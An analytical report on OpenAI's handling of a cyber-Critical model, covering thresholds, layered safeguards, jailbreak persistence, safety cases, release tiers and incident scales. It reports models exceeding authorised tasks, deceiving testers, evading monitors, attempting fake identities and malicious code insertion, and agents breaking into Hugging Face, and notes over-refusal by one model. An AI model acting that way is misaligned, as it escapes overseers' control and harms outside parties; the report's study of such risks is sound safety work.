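OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests that showed large gains in coding and hacking. Testing was still under way, and the announcement gave no scores, so outsiders could not judge how strong the evidence was.

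Without waiting for confirmation, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the weights. It also extended its monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, monitoring was already compulsory when models of Sol's ability or higher used tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in evaluations. From 7 August it was compulsory whenever Astra used tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the amount being monitored. A significant number of tasks were still on hold.

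OpenAI paused some work that summer for reasons other than the threshold. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI responded by stopping some reinforcement learning, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August under new security requirements.

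On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, after its experts had seen it break into the browser and the operating system. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards had to cover severe harm from both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. The model's own actions were also a risk inside the company, before any release. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and released Astra two days later, with tighter limits on its cyber abilities.

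The confirmation changed much less than the August announcement had. Most of the internal restrictions were already in place, so the company did not spend those 25 days working with a Critical model under High-level controls.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed its own written rule. Under the 2025 text, the company halts development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused parts of Astra's development and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. That could satisfy the rule if the stricter controls met the Critical standard, but OpenAI does not appear to have published such a standard, so outsiders cannot check.

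In the same text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, Astra became Critical under the old version, and no new version appears to have come out by early December.

OpenAI has published parts of its newer practice in the meantime. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, gave early guidelines for the evidence the company wants before continuing a training run, and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before outside release. A threshold is supposed to prevent a company from working out its duties only when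 a model is about to trigger them. OpenAI defined the capability in advance but left many of the duties until that point, though the newer rules may well be better than the old ones.

### Faults in the wording

Jackson and colleagues found five recurring faults in the companies' cyber thresholds in January 2026, and Astra's classification illustrates several of them.

The most obvious problem is vague language. Words like "meaningful", "material" and "significant" leave the decision to whoever interprets them, and the interpretation can shift as models improve. "Many" and "hardened" in the Critical threshold are also vague. OpenAI's main published evidence from real products covered one browser and one operating system, which may or may not count as "many", and Irregular saw no attack succeed against fully hardened targets. A stricter reader could have kept Astra at High on the same evidence.

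CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that this model, released in November to vetted customers, helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. That count alone does not show that the model crossed the threshold, which refers to many systems rather than many flaws in one.

Whether a model crosses a threshold can also depend on whether the baseline is fixed or moves as new tools are released. Suppose 5% of novices could complete an attack with the tools of 2021, and four successive models raise the share to 15%, 25%, 35% and 45%. If "significant" uplift means an increase of at least 20 percentage points over the previous model, none of the four crosses the threshold, although novices succeed nine times as often with the fourth model as they did in 2021. Measured against the 2021 tools, the second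 model crosses it. Amazon's threshold has a moving baseline because it compares a model with other publicly available research or tools, while OpenAI's biology threshold has a fixed baseline.

Using only a fixed baseline can also mislead reviewers, who may attribute to a new model help that attackers could already get elsewhere. Reviewers need a fixed baseline to see how far the danger has grown and a current one to see what this release adds. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must find that relaxing them does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival.

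Jackson and colleagues also object to yes-or-no cut-offs, which treat a model just below the line like one far below it. GovAI's researchers suggest reporting how close each model is to the threshold. A threshold's scope can also be unclear, for example when it leaves out the attacker's skill.

The remaining fault is too much attention to novel threats. Jackson and colleagues called the automated takeover of a fully patched network a low-probability event that still depended on several technical advances. That judgement now looks doubtful, given GPT-6.2 Astra's later success on Zero Energy. Their broader point is more convincing, because a threshold that counts only new kinds of attack would miss a large increase in familiar ones, such as the malware development common in Anthropic's account data.

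A few companies have put numbers in their thresholds. Magic's includes a tenfold cut in an expert's cost of finding zero-days. Meta's includes finding flaws that would take human experts at least a month to find. OpenAI's 2023 draft treated a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks. The company later dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

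The duty that a threshold triggers can be as vague as the capability that defines it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risk supports this criticism, since two companies could both make it and accept very different risks.

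### The industry's reply

In its February 2026 report, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that "significant" uplift has no agreed meaning, that companies disagree about what a well-protected target is, and that subjective terms make companies' thresholds hard to compare. It recommends that companies agree on definitions.

The case for capability thresholds is that they are a compromise between two worse alternatives. Training compute, the amount of computing power used to train a model, is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Risk estimates address the danger directly but are too uncertain to apply reliably. The Forum also suggests using compute as a first signal, then comparing the model with a reference model to see whether anything important has changed.

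The Forum recommends basing a classification on several kinds of evidence rather than a single test. This includes whether the model is significantly better than existing resources at planning attacks, finding zero-days, writing complex malware, escalating privileges, and attacking a hardened target on its own. The Forum acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of results is enough to show that a model has crossed the threshold.

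This is a fair description of an immature field, but it does not justify leaving terms undefined. A company can say whether "many" exploits means 5 or 50 even if it is unsure how dangerous 20 would be. The Forum's members write these thresholds, so they could supply the definitions.

OpenAI has since proposed a series of shared thresholds for the whole industry. It wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (1 December). OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

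Using perplexity as a shared measure would make capability thresholds somewhat less vague, but it measures general ability and may miss a jump in hacking skill. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

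### Tests of a usable threshold

The table below applies six tests to OpenAI's Critical wording on zero-days.

| Test | Result | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer write it before testing the model? | Yes, in April 2025 | None needed |
| Does the baseline stay fixed? | Yes. The wording describes an ability and makes no comparison | None needed |
| Is the setup clear? | Partly. The model has tools and no human help, but the budget is open | State the tools and budget, and turn refusals off |
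| Would two teams count the same successes? | No. "Many" has no number and "hardened" has no list of protections | Fix a list of products and keep their normal protections on |
| Is it clear what would show that the model is below? | No | Set the largest number of successes that still counts as below |
| Is the duty concrete? | Partly. A halt is concrete, but it ends when OpenAI meets a standard it had not yet written | Publish the standard before a model comes close |

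The phrase "all severity levels" is also a problem because, read literally, it would exclude a model that could exploit only the most serious flaws, which matter most. The plain-language version in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) omits the phrase, so a reviewer should ask which version the company applies.

A revised threshold could be the ability to break into a quarter of widely used, fully protected products, with no human help and a stated budget for each product. Suppose the developer tests the model on 20 products chosen at random from a list fixed before training. If the model breaks into none or one, the developer can rule out a true success rate of 25% or more with 95% confidence. If it breaks into nine or more, the developer can conclude with the same confidence that the model has crossed the threshold. Two to eight successes would be inconclusive, and the developer would apply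 the full duties under the "cannot rule out" rule.

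## Testing safeguards and choosing the form of release

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical and released it two days later because it judged the model's safeguards good enough. To check that judgement, a reviewer needs to know which attackers each safeguard is meant to stop and how much help those attackers can still get from the model. This also affects the form of the release, since safeguards too weak for the general public may be adequate for a few vetted security firms.

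### Layers of safeguards

Developers combine several safeguards because each one misses some misuse. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse cyber requests that its policy forbids, and added automated filters that check conversations as they happen. A fast classifier flags messages about hacking or biology. A slower model then checks whether the response to a flagged message falls into a high-risk category, and blocks it if so. For higher-risk uses, another filter pauses the output if patterns in the model's internal calculations suggest that harmful content is coming.

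Two stages make sense because attackers are rare. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are malicious, and that the fast classifier flags 95% of those and 1% of the legitimate ones. It then flags 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. If the slower model blocks 90% of the malicious requests it receives and 1% of the legitimate ones, the system stops about 86 malicious requests and 100 legitimate ones. Blocking everything the classifier flagged would stop about ten more malicious requests, at the cost of another 9,900 legitimate ones. (All these rates are invented.)

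OpenAI also looks at what an account does over time. Repeated attempts to chain exploits, for example, can lead to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a review by staff. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, ban it, or switch it to a stricter setting in which Astra refuses most dual-use requests. Companies that build products on Astra can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

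The table below matches the layers to the earlier attacker profiles. The matches are inferred from how each layer works. OpenAI's threat model covers both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations, but does not assign a layer to each.

| Layer | Whom it suits best | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | A novice with one ordinary account | Attackers who can afford many attempts |
| Automated filters | Novices and small groups whose requests get past the refusals | Requests that look harmless on their own |
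| Account checks | A small criminal group that keeps trying | New, fake and stolen accounts |
| Monitoring across conversations | A state team that divides an operation into routine tasks | Harm that happens before anyone notices |
| Access tiers | Anyone who wants the full cyber ability without a legitimate reason | Insiders at approved customers, and stolen accounts |
| Monitoring of the model's own actions | Nobody: here the model exceeds its instructions without a malicious user | Actions that finish before the monitor intervenes |

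The last layer is new for OpenAI's customers. It reads Astra's written reasoning and checks its actions while the model works, and can pause or end a task. OpenAI accepts that the layer may miss misbehaviour or react too late. Coverage also varies by product, and for some requests the system can send an alert but cannot pause the task. Reviewers should therefore complete a table like this one for every product that gives people access to the model. Monitoring may also become harder. OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and says Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers told it to commit sabotage.

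### What a refusal rate measures

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber misuse tests (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), compared with 59% for Sol. The tests used a fixed list of prompts that other AI models had written to get past the refusals of OpenAI's earlier models.

This method probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI says it expected earlier models to score badly on prompts designed against them, and real attackers will design new prompts against Astra. To reduce the problem, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model it had not used to generate training data. A reviewer should ask for separate scores on the two halves. A much lower score on the unfamiliar half would suggest that Astra had mainly learned to recognise attacks like those in its training.

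The 91.5% is also a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting an answer, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The ends of the confidence interval give 44% and 71%. For Sol, the chance would be over 99%.

Real attempts are not independent, for several reasons:

- The model may respond to the same prompt in the same way each time. If Astra always answered 8.5% of the prompts and never answered the rest, sending one randomly chosen prompt ten times would still have only an 8.5% chance of success.
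- Attackers learn from refusals, so a tenth attempt may be more likely to succeed than the first.
- One success can lead to many others. OpenAI thinks that some "universal jailbreaks", which work for many forbidden requests, probably exist for any model of this kind. An attacker who found one might then succeed almost every time.
- The developer learns as well. If it closed an account after three attempts, the attacker would have a 23% chance of getting an answer first, even if the attempts were independent. A second account would raise the chance to 41%, so the value of account checks depends on how hard it is to open another one.

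A test gives better evidence when the attacker can adapt. OpenAI ran one with attacker models that read Astra's replies and changed their strategy over several turns. For a given number of attempts, Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models. Reviewers should look up the result for the number of attempts that their own attacker profile allows.

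A model can also have a high refusal rate because it refuses too much. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, refused 87.5% of the same cyber prompts, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too. Reviewers therefore need to know both how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it allows harmless ones. In biology tests by SecureBio, a non-profit research organisation, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

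### From one layer to the residual risk

OpenAI measured the 91.5% refusal rate without the filters that protect Astra in normal use. If a filter independently blocked 90% of the dangerous answers that got past the refusals, only 0.85% of attempts would succeed, and ten attempts would have about an 8% chance of at least one success. However, the two layers can fail on the same requests. If the filter blocked only half of the dangerous answers that reached it, the chance over ten attempts would be 35%.

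For biology, OpenAI trained the refusals separately from the filters so that they would be less likely to fail together. A reviewer can test whether this worked by measuring the filters on only the requests that the model answered. A score on all the test requests would hide shared failures, because it includes the easy requests that the refusals already stop.

A model's answer may be useless to an attacker, or it may supply the one step the attacker could not do. OpenAI therefore checked whether known ways around its safeguards would let Astra produce working exploits on ExploitBench, the benchmark of browser flaws, and found none that did. It also searched for new ways around them, found some that drew out help with exploit development, and added protections against those. One part of this search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. The testers could see Astra's reasoning and OpenAI's internal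 safety policies, which outside attackers cannot see.

These advantages made the test demanding. Still, the search revealed gaps in the original safeguards, and OpenAI's repairs need equally thorough testing. OpenAI says it is continuing to test them. Its stated aim is to make attacks take considerable time and effort, which is realistic but offers weaker protection against a state team than against a novice.

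As in the earlier ransomware example, the residual risk depends on the share of attackers who can still get enough help from the model to matter. The refusal rate does not measure this share, which could be much higher than 8.5% if groups can make hundreds of attempts, or much lower if the other layers work well.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. It connects the threat model, the capability tests and the safeguard tests to a single claim. A simple one for an imaginary chat version might look like this:

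| Part of the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Main claim: public release will add less than $10 million of expected harm a year | The four points below, together with the harm estimates |
| Novices, criminal groups and state teams account for nearly all plausible harm | Threat intelligence, and a review by someone outside the team |
| Novices cannot complete the exploit step with the help they can still get | A trial with untrained volunteers, with the safeguards on |
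| Fewer than a fifth of criminal groups can get the model's full help | Practitioners' attempts over several days with several accounts |
| State teams gain little over their existing tools | Professionals' times on the same tasks with and without the model |

This format lets critics see which points to challenge. If the trial had only 20 volunteers, for example, the point about novices is weak, and so is the main claim, however good the other evidence is.

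OpenAI's system card includes a public summary of an internal safeguards report that informed its decision to release Astra. The summary names three catastrophic cyber scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. It describes the safeguards at length but does not estimate the remaining risk in each scenario, so outsiders can follow only part of the argument.

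Specialists in older kinds of safety engineering think that AI safety cases fall short. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and makers of aircraft and cars have since adopted them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues mainly that AI researchers start too late. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case early in development and maintain it until they retire the system. Most AI safety cases defend a finished model at release, largely on the grounds that tests found nothing seriously wrong. The paper contrasts this with aviation, where an aircraft's safety comes from decisions made throughout its design and test flights are only part of the evidence.

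They also find gaps in the arguments. In one published AI framework, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyber attacks is backed directly by evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. They warn that a badly made case can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision.

The objection about timing is a good one, because a developer chooses training data, isolates its test environments and protects the weights long before release, and a late safety case may leave these steps unexamined. The guidelines for safety cases during training that OpenAI published in September partly address this. But developers can't yet predict a model's behaviour from its design as well as engineers can predict an engine's, so they have to rely more on tests of the finished model. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from other industries to be hard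 to apply to AI.

Safety cases and security cases have traditionally been separate, and the difference matters a great deal for hacking models. An engine's bird-strike test stays valid from year to year because birds don't adapt to the engine, but attackers will study a safeguard and change their methods. A safety case for a hacking model therefore needs an expiry date and a plan for responding when someone finds a new way past a safeguard.

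UK safety regulation offers a stricter rule for the remaining risk. Whoever is responsible must keep reducing it until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Under that rule, a developer that could halve the remaining risk with a short delay would probably have to wait, even if the model already met the company's own threshold.

### Four forms of release

OpenAI chose a general release with limits for Astra. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin explained that the model's abilities could help defenders fix serious weaknesses but, without safeguards, could also make attackers more effective. OpenAI initially reserved advanced cyber work for a small group of testers. It warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security, and would at first cause more friction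 than it ultimately wanted.

OpenAI gives approved defenders broader access through its Daybreak programme. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with fewer filters, for work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security research, including exploit development. Applicants for both tiers go through identity checks and make legal declarations about how they will use the model.

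The tiers make a large difference to what Astra will do. With ordinary access, it completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. With that same access, it fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of more dangerous requests, such as those to chain exploits or bypass login checks. GPT-5.6-Cyber, an older model in the Red tier, completed 95% of such requests.

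OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber, its next specialist model, to vetted defenders. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, gives the reason as the risk that malicious users could obtain the model and use it for attacks. On 5 November, OpenAI opened it to selected Red customers and planned to admit the rest over the following weeks. A reviewer of such a plan should ask what the company has to learn from the first customers before it admits more, because expanding access by date alone adds little evidence.

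Anthropic likewise limited Claude Mythos Preview, the model that finished AISI's 32-step attack in April, to vetted defenders. According to Shao, the company's Glasswing programme gives them access to capabilities that its public models might block. Google's Fairwind programme offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

A developer can also release one model under two sets of safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This suits a model whose general abilities are useful to everyone but whose hacking ability is useful to few. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that Anthropic and Google also reserve the most cyber-capable configurations of Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash for separate access tiers. The developer can reuse its tests of the underlying model's abilities, but it has to test each set of safeguards separately.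 It also has to check whether someone with ordinary access could get into the less restricted version.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, citing the model's conduct. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in tests and sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

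Vetting customers would not have solved that problem, because an honest customer can still receive a false account of what the model did. The form of release therefore has to depend on where the risk comes from.

| Form | When it fits | What the team should show first |
|---|---|---|
| General release with limits | The safeguards work against people with ordinary accounts | Tests of all the layers together, with as many attempts as each attacker could make |
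| Vetted defenders only | Safeguards strong enough for the public would block most of the useful work | Checks on identity, account security and the customer's own controls |
| One model, two sets of safeguards | Most users do not need the dangerous ability | Tests of both sets, and of the barrier between them |
| Withheld | The model's own behaviour is unsafe, or no available safeguard is adequate | Which new result would reopen the decision |

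### Giving defenders a head start

Vetted access is a form of differential access, giving defenders powerful abilities earlier or more fully than other people. OpenAI argues that defenders have less and less time to prepare before attackers use AI on a large scale. Its GPT-5.6-Cyber model found two flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that an attacker could have combined, and Google fixed a high-severity vulnerability after OpenAI reported the findings. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox. NDTV reports that Mozilla has begun releasing fixes for them, and that OpenAI has sent Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches.

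This is good evidence that the models help defenders, but weaker evidence for giving many customers access, since OpenAI's own researchers did the work. A developer could scan popular open-source software itself and report the flaws without letting anyone else use the model. The case for outside access is strongest where the developer could not do this, such as with a bank's private code or an attack in progress at a hospital. The security firm SpecterOps, an early customer, said that in under a day GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose to publish that testimonial, so it may not be typical.

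Giving defenders early access to a model protects users only if the flaws they find are fixed and users install the fixes. Suppose defenders find 60% of the important flaws before attackers do, maintainers fix 80% of those, and half of the affected users install the fixes in time. Early access then protects users in only 24% of cases. Giving more researchers early access raises the first number, but paying maintainers or making updates easier to install might help more.

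Critics of vetting complain that it excludes small defenders. A large company can complete an application and assign staff to the programme more easily than a volunteer who maintains a widely used software library. OpenAI does accept individuals, and in November it began extending early testing of Astra through Daybreak Blue to more individual researchers. But it limits access in countries it considers high-risk, which can shut out honest defenders there. According to Axios, OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would prevent some legitimate defensive work by agencies and businesses.

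Developers can reduce this drawback by giving access to defenders according to how many other people their work protects. That would favour maintainers of widely used software and security firms that serve schools or small hospitals. Many small organisations would benefit more from a fix or a managed service than from direct access to a hacking model they have no staff to supervise.

Critics also point out that attackers can use open models, which require no vetting. If those models are nearly as good as a new one, restricting the new one slows defenders down and barely affects attackers. If the new model is far better, restricting it protects people until open models catch up. The developer should therefore measure the new model's uplift over the best open one before release and again every few months, and loosen restrictions as the gap closes. OpenAI did something similar in November when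 it opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers on the day it launched the stronger GPT-6 Cyber to a small, selected group.

Admitting a customer to a programme also does not make its use of the model safe. Kale (2026) argues in *The waitlist is not the control* that a vendor's approval does not mean a business is ready to use cyber AI, and that businesses need their own guardrails. An approved company could still give an agent access to its live systems, or let it attack someone else's server. OpenAI accepts that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and from the models' own behaviour.

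In its August rules for Daybreak, OpenAI required individual users to adopt hardware security keys from 1 September. It only recommended that customers isolate the model from sensitive systems and the open internet, specify which systems it may access, and monitor what it does. It also strongly encouraged, but did not require, a setting in which a second model reviews risky actions before they run. A developer that counts on these precautions when estimating residual risk should make them conditions of access and ask each customer for proof, such as the results of testing the isolated environment.

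## Telling a real incident from a theoretical concern

A developer that tests and monitors a hacking model will receive many worrying reports about it. An engineer may argue that the model could disable a power station, while an alert may show that it has connected to someone else's server. If the developer treats both as emergencies, its staff will soon stop responding to either, but if it waits for proof of damage, it will act on the alert too late.

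### A scale of evidence

There appears to be no shared scale for sorting such reports. The scale below draws on practices and cases from 2025 and 2026, and grades how close a danger has come to happening, not how bad it would be. Its time limits are suggestions and don't come from any law or company policy.

| Level | Evidence that places a finding there | Whom to tell, and how fast | What stops |
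|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conjecture | A plausible argument that nobody has tested | The person who maintains the threat model, within a week | Normally nothing |
| 2. Ability shown in a test | The model carries out a dangerous step, and someone has checked the result | The risk owner, within one working day | Release of that configuration, if the result reaches a capability threshold or cannot rule one out; internal work that lacks the matching security |
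| 3. Full attack in a realistic simulation | The model completes a whole harm scenario in an isolated environment with working defences | The risk owner and whoever decides on release, the same day | Release and any widening of access, until tests show that the safeguards stop this attack |
| 4. Contact with real systems, or real misuse without known harm | Logs or an outside report show that the model crossed a real security boundary or helped a real attacker | On-call safety and security staff at once; lawyers the same day; the affected organisation within 24 hours | The run or account within 30 minutes, then every run with the same weakness |
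| 5. Harm | Someone has lost data, money, a service or their safety, and evidence links the loss to the model | As for level 4, plus the chief executive at once and the authorities by the legal deadline | As for level 4, plus the feature or access tier involved |

The levels do not measure difficulty. Astra's attack on a real browser took great skill, but it belongs at level 2 because it covered only one step of a full attack and ran on the testers' own copy of the browser. The models that took over AISI's Zero Energy network reached level 3, though reviewers should record that nobody responded to the alarms.

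If the safeguards block an attacker's request, the finding stays below level 4 because the attacker got no help, but the request is still evidence about who the attackers are. When the model itself attempts an unsanctioned action, the level depends on whether the target is live. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Submitting such code to a live project is a level 4 finding even if the maintainers reject the code, while submitting it to a replica inside the test is a level 2 or 3 finding.

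Staff who are unsure whether a finding belongs at level 4 should treat it as level 4 until they can show otherwise. Doing so unnecessarily causes a short pause, but underrating a real level 4 finding may give an agent hours inside someone else's network.

### Why an early finding can hold a release

Outsiders don't have the model before release, so a developer can't get evidence that they misuse it without releasing it. Findings at levels 2 and 3 are therefore usually the strongest evidence about customers' misuse that a release review will have.

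OpenAI acted on a level 2 finding when it restricted work on Astra on 7 August. It compared the decision with its approach to biology in June 2025, when it strengthened safeguards as its models approached the High threshold. OpenAI later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests, although it knew of no victim.

Suppose a test suggests a 5% chance that a model would enable a $1 billion attack within a year of release, an expected loss of $50 million. A month's delay that costs $10 million, including the lost benefit to defenders, is worthwhile if the extra work removes more than a fifth of the risk. By contrast, a criminal who uses the model to steal $20,000 has caused real harm, at level 5, but the right response may be to close one account and fix the gap that allowed the theft.

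A conjecture should hold a release only if it describes a complete path to severe harm, casts doubt on a claim in the safety case, and comes with a test that could settle it. Otherwise, anyone could block a release by imagining a large enough disaster. The hold should expire on a fixed date if nobody runs the test. Reviewers don't need to debate a level 2 finding in this way if the developer has already written down its thresholds.

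### Severity and known exploitation

Software security teams face a similar problem because they learn of more flaws than they can fix at once. They commonly rank flaws by severity, from 0 to 10, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, but the score is a poor guide to whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. Since 2021, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has therefore kept a separate catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

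A team might reasonably fix a flaw with a severity score of 7 that criminals are exploiting before one with a score of 9.8 that nobody is known to have exploited. Known exploitation shows that attackers have the means and motive to use a flaw, which a severity score can only suggest.

AI developers can give each finding two labels, for its level of evidence and the worst plausible harm. "Level 4, minor" might describe an agent that opened a stranger's unprotected test server, and "level 2, catastrophic" might describe a model that may be able to shut down a power grid. The on-call team should deal with the server first, because the agent may still be connected to it, but the people deciding on the release should worry more about the grid.

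CISA's catalogue lists only exploitation that someone noticed and reported, so a flaw's absence from it is weak evidence of safety. Likewise, a lack of misuse reports is weak evidence that a model is safe. The comparison is also limited because a team that postpones a fix can change its mind the next day, while a developer cannot recall published weights.

### What the law counts as an incident

Legal definitions mostly cover the top of the scale. The table summarises the main texts. A reviewer should check their current wording before relying on it, since legislators have already amended New York's law once.

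| Text | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
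| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents, in wording that the amendments brought closer to California's | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving the signatory's model | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights |
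| OECD definitions | An incident is an event in which an AI system leads to harm; a hazard is one that could plausibly lead to an incident | None, since the definitions are for classifying events |

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent that broke into a company and copied its customer records would probably not meet that threshold. It might still meet the deception test, which requires no injury, if it hid its actions from the developer's monitors. Investigators should therefore record whether the model concealed anything, even when the damage is small.

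California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, and New York's from when the developer determines that one has occurred. A developer with poor monitoring may therefore report late without breaking either rule. Internal deadlines should run from an earlier point, when an alert or outside report arrives.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, classes an event as an incident only if it caused harm. An intrusion that damaged nothing could therefore count as a hazard, although it would be at level 4 on the scale above. The August finding about Astra also fits that description. Reviewers should not rely on databases of such events for the details. For example, OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), an AI-generated entry that does not represent the organisation's official views, says that OpenAI paused Astra's development,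 but the company paused only part of it.

Internal definitions can be broader than legal ones. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes an incident response plan with definitions written for operational decisions. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff assess the severity and notify the right teams, and the company separately analyses whether the law requires it to report the incident. This division is sensible because a responder should not have to interpret a statute before stopping an agent. But the framework does not include the plan's severity levels or internal time limits, so outsiders cannot check how quickly a report would reach someone with authority.

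### The 30-minute rule

In August 2026, OpenAI published a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags a concern. The system runs detectors on the model's internal activity at every token. These pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

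If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to determine conclusively that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, much as the "cannot rule out" rule does for capability thresholds. It also makes a pause the default when information is missing. Without the rule, a team still looking for the right log after two hours could leave the agent running.

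The two periods together allow up to an hour between the first sign of trouble and the pause. That may be fast enough for long attacks, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, but it is too slow to stop an agent from uploading a confidential file, which may take seconds. Another problem, raised in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), is that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real aims. A monitor that relies on that reasoning may never issue the alert that starts this process.

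To stop training runs faster, OpenAI's September guidelines propose an alert that pages an on-call person and automatically pauses the run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines also recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, so that investigators can trust the record.

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that must authorise every request for model output in its research systems. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the service halts a job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests. The 35 seconds begin only when a person or monitoring system gives that instruction, so they exclude the time needed to notice the problem.

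### Why most alerts are false

Even a very accurate monitor will mostly raise false alarms if real violations are rare. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 jobs, of which 10 involve a real violation. The monitor detects 99% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other jobs. (These rates are invented.)

| | Jobs | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Real violation | 10 | 9.9 |
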